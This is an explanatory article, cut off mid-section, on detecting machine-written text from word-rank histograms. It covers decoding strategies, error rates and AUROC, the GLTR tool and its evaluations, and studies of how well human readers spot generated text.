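# Detecting machine-generated text from word-rank histograms, and how far such detectors can be trusted

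## Word ranks, decoding and the measures of a detector's accuracy

Machine-text detection means judging from a text's wording whether a person or a language model wrote it. A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue, and it can write by repeatedly predicting a word and adding it to the text. One family of detectors uses a language model to estimate how likely each word in a finished text was at its position, and treats a text made mostly of likely words as probably machine-written. The best-known tool of this family, *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), colours each word by its rank in the model's list of predictions.

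Such a test can involve two language models, a generator that wrote the text and a detection model that scores it. They are often different models because the person running the test seldom knows which generator to suspect.

### Probability, rank, entropy and perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results add up to 1 (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Real vocabularies hold tens of thousands of tokens, but suppose a model has only five candidates to continue "The dog chased the", with these invented probabilities: cat 0.50, ball 0.25, car 0.15, squirrel 0.07, moon 0.03.

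A token's rank is its position when all candidates are sorted from most to least probable. Here "cat" has rank 1 and "moon" has rank 5. The few most likely candidates form the head of the distribution, and the many unlikely ones form its tail. Rank does not depend on the size of the gaps between probabilities, so "cat" would still have rank 1 if its probability were 0.96, or if it were 0.21 and the others were just below that.

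Entropy measures how uncertain the model is before the next token appears, which rank does not show. It is calculated in bits as H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all candidates. The five probabilities above give 1.83 bits. Five equally likely words would give 2.32, the maximum for five candidates, and a distribution with "cat" at 0.96 and the others at 0.01 each would give only 0.32. Unlike probability and rank, entropy does not depend on which word actually comes next.

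Perplexity summarizes a model's token probabilities over a whole text in one number. Suppose the sentence is "The dog chased the ball" and the model gave its five tokens the probabilities 0.20, 0.05, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.25. Their product is 1/8,000. Perplexity is the n-th root of the inverse of that product, where n is the number of tokens, so here it is the fifth root of 8,000, or about 6.0. On average, the tokens were as hard to predict as if each had been one of six equally likely options. Replacing "ball" with "cat" lowers the perplexity to 5.3, and replacing it with "moon" raises it to 9.2. Taking the root makes texts of different lengths comparable, but Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities from two models are hard to compare if the models split text into tokens differently.

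### Decoding strategies

The generator uses a rule, called the decoding strategy, to choose each token from the probabilities. This rule determines how often words from the tail appear.

Greedy decoding always takes the token of rank 1, so the same opening always leads to the same text, which tends to be generic and repetitive. Untruncated sampling, also called pure or ancestral sampling, draws each token with the probability the model gave it, so "moon" turns up three times in a hundred. A full vocabulary, unlike the five-word example, has a tail of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together come up often enough to make a text incoherent. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) named this the "unreliable tail" in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. The rules in common use therefore sample, but remove the tail or make it less likely.

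Temperature reshapes the whole distribution. The generator raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most probable words, a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and as T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

Top-k sampling instead cuts off the tail by keeping only the k likeliest tokens, rescaling their probabilities and drawing from those. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.8, the set is "cat", "ball" and "car", because the first two reach only 0.75. The number of tokens kept changes from one position to the next. If "cat" had a probability of 0.96, top-p would keep it alone, whereas top-k with k = 2 would also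 keep a word with a probability of about 0.01.

The repetition penalty counters the tendency of greedy decoding to fall into loops. Greedy decoding is useful for factual questions. Asked for the capital of Australia, a good model puts Canberra first but leaves some probability to Sydney and Melbourne, so sampling sometimes produces a wrong answer, while greedy decoding produces the right one. *CTRL* (2019) proposed near-greedy decoding that divides the raw score of every token that has already occurred by about 1.2. Suppose "cat" appeared earlier in the story about the dog, and the raw scores behind the five probabilities are 3.91, 3.22, 2.71, 1.95 and 1.10. The penalty reduces the first score to 3.26, and "cat" falls from 50% to 34%, barely ahead of "ball". With a factor of 1.3, "cat" drops to second place and greedy decoding writes "ball". A detection model that applies no penalty records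 "ball" at rank 2.

The table gives the chance of each word, in rounded percentages, under each rule.

| Decoding strategy | cat | ball | car | squirrel | moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untruncated sampling | 50 | 25 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| Greedy | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 73 | 18 | 7 | 1 | under 1 |
| Temperature 2 | 35 | 25 | 19 | 13 | 9 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 67 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 56 | 28 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
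| Sampling with repetition penalty 1.2 on "cat" | 34 | 33 | 20 | 9 | 4 |

Depending on which of these rules is used, the same model can produce text that is either more or less predictable than human writing. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, the openings of web documents, had it write 5,000 continuations under each rule, and measured perplexity with the same model. The human originals had a perplexity of 12.4. Greedy text had a perplexity of 1.5 and top-k text with k = 40 had 6.9, both far more predictable than the human text. Untruncated sampling gave 22.7, which is less predictable, and top-p with p = 0.95 gave 13.1, close to the human figure.

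Generators usually combine several of these rules. According to *LZ Penalty* (2025), the industry's standard sampler offers temperature, top-k, top-p and a repetition or frequency penalty, though recent frontier chat models largely manage without the penalty. Someone who finds a text online usually has no record of the settings used to generate it.

### Threshold, error rates and AUROC

A detector's output is a score. To get a verdict, someone has to choose a threshold and flag every text that scores at or above it. Suppose a detector gives higher scores to more machine-like texts and has scored ten whose origin is known:

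- machine-written: 0.92, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.58
- human-written: 0.78, 0.66, 0.61, 0.52, 0.45

The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. Both rates depend on the threshold.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
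| 0.70 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.80 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

An advertised accuracy of "99%" therefore carries little information. If it means the share of machine texts caught, any detector can reach it with a low enough threshold, as the first row of the table shows. If it means the share of all verdicts that are right, it depends on the mix of texts. A program that flags everything is 99% accurate on 99 machine texts and one human text, but its false positive rate is 100%. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve detectors on a shared collection of more than six million generated texts and found that the detectors could match the accuracies in viral reports, but only at similarly high false positive rates. ZeroGPT, a commercial product, had a false positive rate of at least 16.9% at every threshold tried. *RAID* therefore compares how many machine texts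 each detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 5% of the human texts. A detector with that false positive rate still wrongly flags fifty of every thousand human essays.

GLTR's score runs from 0 to 1, but it is not the probability that a machine wrote the text, and it has no natural threshold. In a table that repeats an analysis from RAID, *Who Writes What* (2025) gives GLTR's false positive rate as 100% at a threshold of 0.25, 99.3% at 0.5, 21.0% at 0.75 and 0.05% at 0.95. A user who took 0.5 as a neutral midpoint would have misclassified nearly every human-written text in the collection.

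Researchers who want a single figure that doesn't depend on a threshold mostly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, the interpretation used in *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023). The ten scores above form 25 pairs of one machine text and one human text, and the machine text scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

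The AUROC can hide the errors that matter most. If the highest human score were 0.95 instead of 0.78, the machine text would still score higher in 18 of the 25 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.72, but a threshold high enough to avoid flagging any human text would catch no machine text. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, rank the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate above the AUROC because they consider false accusations harmful in schools, science and workplaces.

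An AUROC below 0.5 means that human texts tend to score as more machine-like than machine texts. Reversing the sign of every score in the first example would turn its AUROC from 0.84 into 0.16 without destroying any information. Mitchell and colleagues got some AUROCs below 0.5 when they tried average entropy as a signal. They counted high entropy as a mark of machine text because that direction had worked more often than not. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.61 on news articles, but between 0.34 and 0.42 on short stories, where machine texts tended to have lower entropy than human texts.

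The generator's settings can cause a much sharper reversal of the same kind. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, tested Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models, on texts from the small model Llama-3.2-3B. Its AUROC was 0.99 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.02 at 1.1. An AUROC of 0.02 means that the scores separate the two kinds of text almost perfectly, but in the wrong order. Anyone who knew the temperature could reverse the verdict, but someone who did not would clear the machine texts and accuse the human writers. Dubois and colleagues suggest a second threshold to flag texts whose scores are implausibly far on the human side.

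### Zero-shot and trained detectors

Binoculars and the entropy test are zero-shot detectors. They compare a quantity from a language model, such as average probability, rank or entropy, with a threshold, without learning from examples of human and machine writing. A trained detector is a classifier fitted to texts labelled as human or machine, usually by fine-tuning a smaller language model such as RoBERTa.

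Trained detectors do very well on texts like those they were trained on but can fail on other material. Mitchell and colleagues found that trained detectors matched or beat their own zero-shot method on English news but failed altogether on German. Accuracy can also drop when only the human-written texts differ from those used in training. Dubois and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier on texts from a mixture of decoding strategies, and its accuracy was at least 95% for every setting they tested. Average accuracy fell to 72% when they replaced the human test texts with news articles from another source.

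Sometimes a detector gives wrong verdicts only because its threshold is badly set. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026), which compares trained detectors on texts unlike their training data, reports erratic verdicts at the default threshold of 0.5, although one of the classifiers had an AUROC of 0.995 on the same texts. A second classifier had an AUROC of 0.806, and no threshold could have made it reliable. Zero-shot detectors also have this difficulty. They need no labelled examples to produce a score, but measuring their false positive rate requires running them on texts known to be written by people.

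Much of this work goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2. The model was so fluent that OpenAI at first withheld the full version, fearing it would be used for misleading news articles, faked social media posts and spam. Cornell University researchers later found, according to MIT Technology Review, that readers believed GPT-2's news articles nearly as often as New York Times articles. Gehrmann and colleagues built GLTR with false articles, misleading reviews and fake public comments in mind, and they wanted people without technical training to be able to use and understand it.

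## The rank histogram and the GLTR tool

GLTR (Giant Language model Test Room, pronounced "glitter") is a web tool. In their introduction to it, Strobelt and Gehrmann argue that a generator fools readers by keeping to the most likely words, while people more often choose words that are hard to predict but make sense for the subject. GLTR uses colours to show this difference, and the reader judges whether a machine wrote the text.

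### Tests, colours and graphs

The tool runs the text through a detection model and records three quantities at each position: the probability of the token that appears, the rank of that token, and the entropy of the whole distribution. In the dog example, the word "ball" has a probability of 0.25 and rank 2, and the entropy at that position is 1.83 bits.

Probability and rank show whether a word came from the head of the distribution. Entropy is low when the preceding words are so familiar to the model that a few continuations take nearly all the probability. Gehrmann and colleagues treat low entropy as a sign of machine writing, but they note that Lavergne, Urvoy and Yvon found the opposite in 2008, and they attribute the change to improved language models. Mitchell and colleagues later treated high entropy as a sign of machine writing.

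The public version of GLTR offers two detection models. GPT-2 117M, the smallest GPT-2, predicts each token from the tokens before it. For BERT, a 2018 Google model, GLTR blanks out each word in turn, and BERT predicts it from the 30 words on either side. Later words therefore affect the rank. In "chased the ___ up a tree", for example, the words after the blank make "ball" much less likely.

The main display colours the text by rank:

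- green for ranks 1 to 10
- yellow for ranks 11 to 100
- red for ranks 101 to 1,000
- purple for everything beyond 1,000

Users can change these limits. They can also switch to a second colouring, based on the probability of the actual word divided by that of the most likely word. For "ball", this ratio is 0.25/0.50, or 0.5. If "cat" had a probability of 0.96 and "ball" were the second most likely word at 0.01, "ball" would still have rank 2 and appear in green, but its ratio would fall to about 0.01.

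Three graphs appear above the text. One is the text's rank histogram, which shows the number of words of each colour. The other two show the distributions of the probability ratios and the entropies. Hovering over a word shows the model's five most likely predictions for that position, with their probabilities.

Gehrmann and colleagues demonstrate the display on a well-known sample from the largest GPT-2, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The sample contains no purple words and very few red ones, even though the detection model is a much smaller model from the same family. A New York Times article and a scientific abstract contain far more of both. *Visual forensics to detect fake text*, a 2019 news item from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), runs the tool on a more extreme example of human writing, a passage of *Finnegans Wake*.

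One of the demonstrations shows that colour also depends on content. The Washington Post used a system called Heliograf to write reports on local sports and elections. Strobelt and Gehrmann found that almost everything in one of Heliograf's sports reports was green and yellow except the names of players and teams. They also observed that the informative parts of a text nearly always appear in red or purple, because surprising words convey the message. A text with little new information will therefore tend to look green even if a person wrote it.

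### From a histogram to a score

Suppose GLTR has ranked the tokens of two invented texts, each 200 tokens long.

| Rank band | Colour | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | green | 156 (78%) | 130 (65%) |
| 11–100 | yellow | 34 (17%) | 46 (23%) |
| 101–1,000 | red | 8 (4%) | 17 (8.5%) |
| above 1,000 | purple | 2 (1%) | 7 (3.5%) |

Both texts are mostly green, so the dominant colour would not separate them. But text B has 24 tokens outside the top 100, 2.4 times as many as text A, which has 10. Gehrmann and colleagues measured a similar gap in real texts. Words outside the top 100 were 2.41 times as frequent in human-written texts as in generated ones when GPT-2 did the ranking, and 1.67 times as frequent when BERT did.

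Logistic regression turns such a histogram into a single score. It multiplies the share of each band by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a number z, and converts z into a value between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). Three of the four shares are enough, since the fourth is whatever remains of 100%. With invented weights, let z = 3 − 0.05 × yellow − 0.2 × red − 0.3 × purple, where each colour stands for its percentage:

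- Text A: z = 3 − 0.85 − 0.80 − 0.30 = 1.05, for a score of 0.74.
- Text B: z = 3 − 1.15 − 1.70 − 1.05 = −0.90, for a score of 0.29.

A threshold of 0.5 would flag text A but not text B. In practice, a program finds the weights by adjusting them until the scores match the labels on a set of example texts as closely as possible. Unlike GLTR's coloured display, this classifier needs labelled examples, so it is a trained detector, although a very small one.

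Longer texts are also easier to classify. If each token independently had a 5% chance of falling outside the top 100 in machine text and a 12% chance in human text, 200 tokens would contain about 10 and 24 such tokens, with standard deviations of about 3 and 5. The counts for the two kinds of text would seldom overlap. In a paragraph of 50 tokens, the expected counts would be 2.5 and 6, with standard deviations of about 1.5 and 2.3, so many texts could belong to either kind.

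### The classifier test

Gehrmann and colleagues tested this approach on 50 articles from each of six sources. Three sources were machines: the largest GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.7, the same model with top-k sampling at k = 40, and Heliograf. The human-written texts came from children's books, the New York Times, and abstracts in *Nature* and *Science*. They trained a classifier on two human and two machine sources, tested it on the remaining human and machine sources, and repeated this for all nine combinations.

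For comparison, they also trained classifiers on the average probability of the words and on a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs but not word order. The table gives the average AUROC and its spread.

| Features | With GPT-2 117M | With BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the rank bands | 0.87 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.09 |
| Average probability | 0.71 ± 0.25 | 0.70 ± 0.27 |
| Bag of words (no language model) | 0.63 ± 0.11 | 0.63 ± 0.11 |

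The rank bands did best by a clear margin, while average probability was erratic. A classifier with a single feature can only rank texts in the order of that feature or in reverse, so the large spread means that average probability separated some pairs of sources well and others badly or in the wrong direction. It was probably weak partly because very unlikely words barely affect an average. Lowering a surprising word's probability from 0.005 to 0.00005 hardly changes the mean, but it can move the word from yellow to purple.

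BERT's result is the better evidence that the method can work without access to the generator, because GPT-2 117M belongs to the same family as the model under test. But the range of generators was narrow. Two of the three machine sources were the same model, so in six of the nine combinations the classifier had already trained on text from the model it was tested on. Both GPT-2 settings also suppress unlikely words, and the experiment included no text from untruncated sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues found less predictable than human writing.

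Gehrmann and colleagues also report the classifier's odds ratios. An odds ratio above 1 means that a feature raises the odds that a person wrote the text. The ratio was 5.32 for words outside the top 100 and 0.09 for words of rank 1. The direction fits the theory, but the size is hard to interpret because the paper gives no unit. If each word outside the top 100 multiplied the odds by 5.32, the 24 such words in text B would make human authorship almost certain, and so would the 10 in text A.

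According to the paper, the classifier used the four colour bands, but these odds ratios are for different ones. Rank 1 is only part of the green band, and "outside the top 100" combines red and purple. The researchers either fitted the classifier to a different division or calculated the odds ratios separately. In *To Burst or Not to Burst*, Sasse, Sarioglu Kayi and colleagues (2024) fit a logistic regression to bands they describe as 0–10, 10–100, 100–1,000 and so on. These match the colours, except that ranks 10 and 100 each fall in two bands as written. A "GLTR" score in a later comparison therefore comes from a reconstruction of the classifier, and different reconstructions may give different scores.

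### The test with students

GLTR was meant to help people judge texts, so Gehrmann and colleagues also tested it with 35 volunteers from a university class in language processing. Each student first read five texts without the colours and had 90 seconds to decide which were real. After a short tutorial on the display, the student judged five more texts with the colours. Each round contained two GPT-2 texts, one Heliograf report and two New York Times texts, assigned to the rounds at random. Accuracy rose from 54.2% without the colours to 72.3% with them.

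The random assignment rules out the possibility that the second round had easier texts, but it does not separate the effect of the colours from other changes between the rounds. Participants always used the display second, after practising on five texts and taking a tutorial that showed a human-written and a generated passage side by side. The study had no group that took the tutorial without seeing the colours, so it did not measure how much the display itself contributed.

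Three of every five texts were machine-generated, so a student who answered "machine" every time would have scored 60%. The students scored below 60% without the colours and about 12 points above it with them. Part of the gain could have come from students suspecting all texts more readily. The paper does not give the two error rates for the second round. Students would have reached 72.3% accuracy if they had caught every machine text and wrongly suspected 69% of the newspaper texts, or if they had suspected no newspaper text and caught only 54% of the machine texts.

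Its figures for the first round are not quite consistent. The students trusted 68.6% of the Heliograf texts, 51.4% of the GPT-2 texts and 56.0% of all texts. If every student judged all five texts, they trusted 38 of the 70 newspaper texts, and their overall accuracy was 47%, not the published 54.2%. The 54.2% does match the share of newspaper texts they recognized. The baseline for their improvement is therefore less certain than the published figure suggests.

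The paper's results section reports the two percentages as accuracy over real and fake texts together, but its abstract calls them a detection rate for fake text, which would be a true positive rate. Harvard SEAS likewise wrote that students identified about 50% of AI-generated text without the tool and 72% with it.

Some students noticed signs of machine writing that word ranks do not capture, such as GPT-2 repeating the name Pérez in the unicorn story where a person would have written "he", and Heliograf using parallel sentence structures. Of the students, 42.1% thought the interface had made them more accurate.

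### Later studies of readers with and without help

Later experiments help to separate the effects of practice, instruction and display, though they did not repeat the GLTR study with its colours. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was human. Half the participants, chosen at random, were told after each pair whether they had been right. They averaged 65.1% correct, and their odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each pair. The others averaged 55.4%, where guessing would give 50%, and did not improve. Practice without feedback is therefore unlikely to explain the GLTR students' gain, which leaves the tutorial and the colours as possible explanations.

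In the same experiment, participants without feedback were wrong more than half the time when they felt most certain. They also tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one, so their odds of being right were 7.9 times as high when it was. With feedback, the factor fell to 3.4.

A small experiment suggests that teaching readers what to look for can matter more than highlighting it. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026) asked one student to judge which of 120 introductions to linguistics articles were AI-generated. Claude Opus 4.8 had written half of them. The student had read a guide to the parts of a typical introduction, such as reviewing earlier research or pointing out a gap, and a summary of how models and people arrange them. Coloured highlights marked these parts in half the introductions.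 The student judged 54 of the 60 highlighted introductions correctly, and the same number of the 60 without highlights.

The student reported working out the structure mentally when the colours were missing. The tutorial in the GLTR study might also have taught the students something they could have used without the display. This comparison is only tentative, because word ranks are much harder to estimate by eye than the structure of an argument, and one reader in one field is weak evidence.

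Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, included a control group, which the GLTR study lacked. They randomly assigned 1,277 people to read short Reddit posts either alone or with one of six kinds of AI-written hints, and collected 14,789 judgements. People had written half the posts before ChatGPT existed, and the other half were rewrites by GPT-5.4, which was instructed to sound like a real Reddit user. The hints described what to look for but gave no verdict.

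Readers without hints were right 50.2% of the time, no better than guessing. With five of the six kinds of hints, they were right only 51.2% to 55.2% of the time, and with the sixth, 63.8%. To produce the sixth kind, Shu and colleagues recorded more than 21,000 human judgements of posts with hints and built a program that predicted how a reader would respond to a given hint. They then trained a language model to write hints that the program predicted would lead readers to the right answer.

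Most of the additional gain came from machine-written posts, because the ordinary hints tended to suggest that a person had written them. In one generated post, a hint could cite the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too" as informal, emotional language, which suggests a person, or as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests a machine. For machine-written posts, fewer than 40% of the hints from each of the five weaker methods pointed towards a machine, compared with 81.4% from the best method. A display can thus describe the text accurately and still mislead its reader. Even with the best hints, readers mistook a third of the human posts for machine writing.

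Some people do far better without any aid. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge English non-fiction articles. Four who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, caught 56.7% of GPT-4o articles but also wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Five who used such models heavily for writing and editing caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. These five judged 300 articles in all, including paraphrased ones and some that the generator had disguised as human writing. Their majority vote was wrong only once, missing an article by o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model.

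The experts looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", along with formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The inexperienced readers often took any unusual or elaborate word as a sign of a machine. GLTR treats a word that is hard to predict as evidence of a human author, so its rank colours might correct this common mistake. But an overused word such as "crucial" may have a high or low rank depending on the sentence, so the colours would not reliably reveal the sign that experts found most useful.

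The experts' majority vote was nearly perfect, but their individual results varied. Over the 300 articles, individual true positive rates ranged from 59.3% to 97.3% and false positive rates from 1.3% to 12%. One expert caught at least 86.7% of the machine-generated articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro and none of the disguised ones, because they trusted an informal tone too much. The vote produced no false positives on 150 human articles, which is still compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 2%. Russell and colleagues also looked for people like their first outstanding reader, so the five experts' results show what skilled readers can achieve, not how an average heavy user would perform.

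### Finding the machine-written parts of a shared text

All these experiments assume that a text has one author, but many documents now mix sentences by a person with sentences by a model. Although GLTR colours each word separately, a green word is weak evidence of whether a person or a model wrote it. In text B, which has the human-like histogram, 65% of the words are green.

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text*, measured how weak the evidence from a single token is. They used a newer score instead of ranks, though it also comes from a language model's token probabilities. In texts that alternated between human-written sentences and continuations by a small Google model, the score of a single token separated human from machine tokens with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.61.

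They address this by averaging each token's score with those of its neighbours, giving the nearest ones the most weight. Authorship usually changes only after a phrase or a sentence, so most neighbours have the same author as the token. Averaging 15 independent scores with equal weight would reduce the random variation by a factor of about 3.9, the square root of 15. But near a change of author, a wide window includes scores from text by the other author. The method therefore tests increasingly wide windows around each token and keeps the widest one whose average is still statistically compatible with those of all the narrower ones.

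On mixed texts with continuations by three newer models, from Google, xAI and Anthropic, the median AUROC within a document was between 0.84 and 0.89. The researchers then tested the method on CoAuthor, a collection of 1,445 stories and essays by 63 people who could accept, reject or edit suggestions from GPT-3 as they wrote. The AUROC fell to 0.765, compared with 0.703 for the best competing method. A detector trained to label tokens on artificial mixtures scored 0.491, no better than guessing.

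Part of the difficulty with CoAuthor is deciding who wrote each word. If a writer typed the first letter and accepted the model's completion, Lu and colleagues counted the whole word as human. Editing makes authorship even less clear, since a person may keep a suggested sentence but replace half its words.

The AUROC also does not show how many human words the method would wrongly mark. To turn scores into labels, Lu and colleagues split each document's tokens into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, setting the threshold so that scores within each group are as similar as possible. This always produces two groups unless all the scores are identical. The method would therefore mark some words as machine-written even in a document that one person wrote alone, so it can help locate a model's contribution only if there is separate reason to believe the document contains one.

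## The assumption that machines choose likely words

A rank histogram can reveal a machine only under three conditions:

- The generator takes most of its tokens from the head of its own distribution.
- People use the tail more often than the generator does.
- The detection model ranks tokens much as the generator does, so that a likely word for one is also a likely word for the other.

Experiments on decoding usually avoid testing the last condition by generating and scoring texts with the same model or a closely related one. They mainly test whether machines keep to the words ranked most likely while people do not.

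The assumption that machines choose likely words is open to doubt on theoretical grounds. Training pushes a language model to give each token the probability that a person would use it at that point. If a model did this perfectly and its text were sampled from the untruncated probabilities, that text would have the same rank histogram as human text. Any difference must come from the decoding strategy or the model's errors.

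### How often people use the tail

In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) had five open models rank the tokens of human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles. The median rank was 1 or 2, so at most positions the writer used a word that the model ranked at or near the top. The mean rank was between 50 and 155, because a minority of words ranked very low. For each decoding rule, the researchers then counted the human tokens it would have excluded and measured how much probability the models had given to all the tokens outside that rule's limit.

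| Decoding rule | Human tokens outside the limit | Probability outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.8% | 18% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% | 8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.6 | 29.6% | 28% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.8% | 8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 4.7% | 4% |

The two columns nearly agree, so people used the tail about as often as the models predicted, although Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that agreement on average does not show that the individual probabilities are right. A generator that samples without a limit should then use the tail about as often as people do, at least while its text stays similar to human text. With top-k sampling at k = 50, the generator never picks a token outside the top 50, while a person does about 16 times in 200 tokens. People use the tail more than machines do mainly because the usual decoding rules keep machines out of it.

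The words that people take from the tail are mostly content words, such as nouns and verbs. In a separate test with three sizes of GPT-2, 42.4% of the tokens in content words fell outside the top 10, compared with 12.0% of those in function words such as "the" and "of". The share also varies with genre. Averaged over the five models, it was 20.4% for Wikipedia, 18.1% for fiction and 15.7% for news.

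News also gave the weakest contrast between human and machine text in Luo, Meng and colleagues (2026), *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection*. They had Llama2-13B continue the openings of BBC articles, stories and Reddit answers, using top-k sampling with k = 50, and scored the results with a different model, GPT-J-6B. People chose words outside the top 90% of the probability more often than the generator did, but the gap was smallest for the BBC articles. This is a drawback for GLTR, whose designers had false news articles in mind.

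The histogram also depends on the detection model. Garcés Arias and colleagues tested a news passage about events of January 2026, which none of their models could have seen in training. GPT-2 XL placed 24.6% of the passage's tokens outside the top 10, while the newer Qwen2-7B placed only 14.8% there. This is only one passage, but the difference is in the expected direction, since a better model predicts human writing better. The same article therefore looks more machine-like under a better model, and a threshold set with one detection model cannot be used with another.

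### Rank histograms of GPT-2 text

In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues rebuilt the histogram classifier and tested it on GPT-2 Large. For each decoding strategy, they trained it on 250,000 generated passages and as many human passages from the kind of web pages on which GPT-2 was trained. The test passages were 192 tokens long, and they used GPT-2 Large as both the generator and the detection model.

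Ippolito and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to two histograms of word ranks. The first had four bands: rank 1, ranks 2 to 5, ranks 6 to 100, and ranks above 100. They present these as GLTR's bands, although they do not match the tool's colours. The second histogram divided GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens into 50 equal bands, so the first band contained all ranks up to 1,000. The table compares the regressions with a fine-tuned BERT classifier and with university students who had first gone through ten examples as a group.

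| Decoding strategy | Four bands (AUROC) | Fifty bands (AUROC) | Fine-tuned BERT (AUROC) | Students (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 64% |
| Top-p, p = 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Untruncated sampling | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 71% |

The four-band histogram was barely better than guessing, whereas Gehrmann and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.87. Ippolito and colleagues attribute the gap to the human texts. Gehrmann and colleagues had compared GPT-2's output with children's books, newspaper articles and scientific abstracts, so their classifier may have partly been distinguishing genres. A classifier loses that advantage when the human texts resemble the generator's training data.

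This explanation is plausible for untruncated and top-p text. Both strategies leave all or nearly all of the tail available, and a model that has learned how often people use the tail will use it about as often. The score of 0.52 for top-k text is much harder to accept. With k at 40, GPT-2 cannot produce a token that it ranks below 40, so the band beyond 100 should be empty in generated text. If only 5% of human tokens fell into that band, a human passage of 192 tokens would contain about ten of them. That difference alone should separate the two kinds of text almost perfectly. A different split into tokens or a missing opening word could have shifted the ranks, but the paper considers only the choice of human texts as a cause.

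The other columns show that top-k sampling, the decoding strategy that was hardest for the students to detect, was the easiest for BERT. People notice contradictions and odd statements, which often begin when the model samples an improbable word. Top-k sampling prevents many of these choices, but it also makes common words too frequent, which readers tend to miss. Ippolito and colleagues found that the 500 most common first tokens accounted for 80% of the top-k samples, while at least 1,100 were needed to cover the same share of human text.

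This trade-off between fooling people and fooling detectors does not hold for every strategy. Garcés Arias and colleagues compared people's quality ratings of 300 texts with the scores of a classifier that used only average predictability and variety of wording, and found almost no correlation (0.097). The most detectable texts came from beam search, which follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable. People rated these texts the worst, at 2.0 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for human writing. Removing the tail of unlikely words makes text more convincing up to a point. Beyond that point, the text becomes dull and repetitive, and both people and detectors can easily recognize it.

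Repeated long phrases can help identify machine-generated text even when the frequencies of single tokens do not. Gallé, Rozen and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised and Distributional Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, note that top-p and untruncated samples reproduce the overall word frequencies of human text almost exactly. But in a large collection, generated documents share more long strings, such as "they had nothing to do with", than human documents do. The researchers labelled documents containing such strings as machine-written, trained many small classifiers on these rough labels, and ranked the whole collection by the classifiers' votes. Half the documents were by GPT-2. Among the 5,000 ranked most suspicious, over 90% were machine-written for top-k text and over 80% for top-p text from the largest model tested. The method needs thousands of documents, and finding one of these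 phrases in a single document is not evidence that a machine wrote it.

### Changing only the decoding strategy

*Deepfake Text Detection* (Pu, Sarwar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test of the genre explanation, because its human texts also came from the kind of web pages used to train GPT-2. The researchers rebuilt GLTR's classifier with GPT-2 XL as both generator and detection model, and trained it on 4,000 human and 4,000 generated texts. The classifier used up to 512 tokens of each text and counted how many ranked in the top 10, 100 and 1,000. The researchers generated the machine texts with top-k sampling (k = 40) at a temperature of 0.7.

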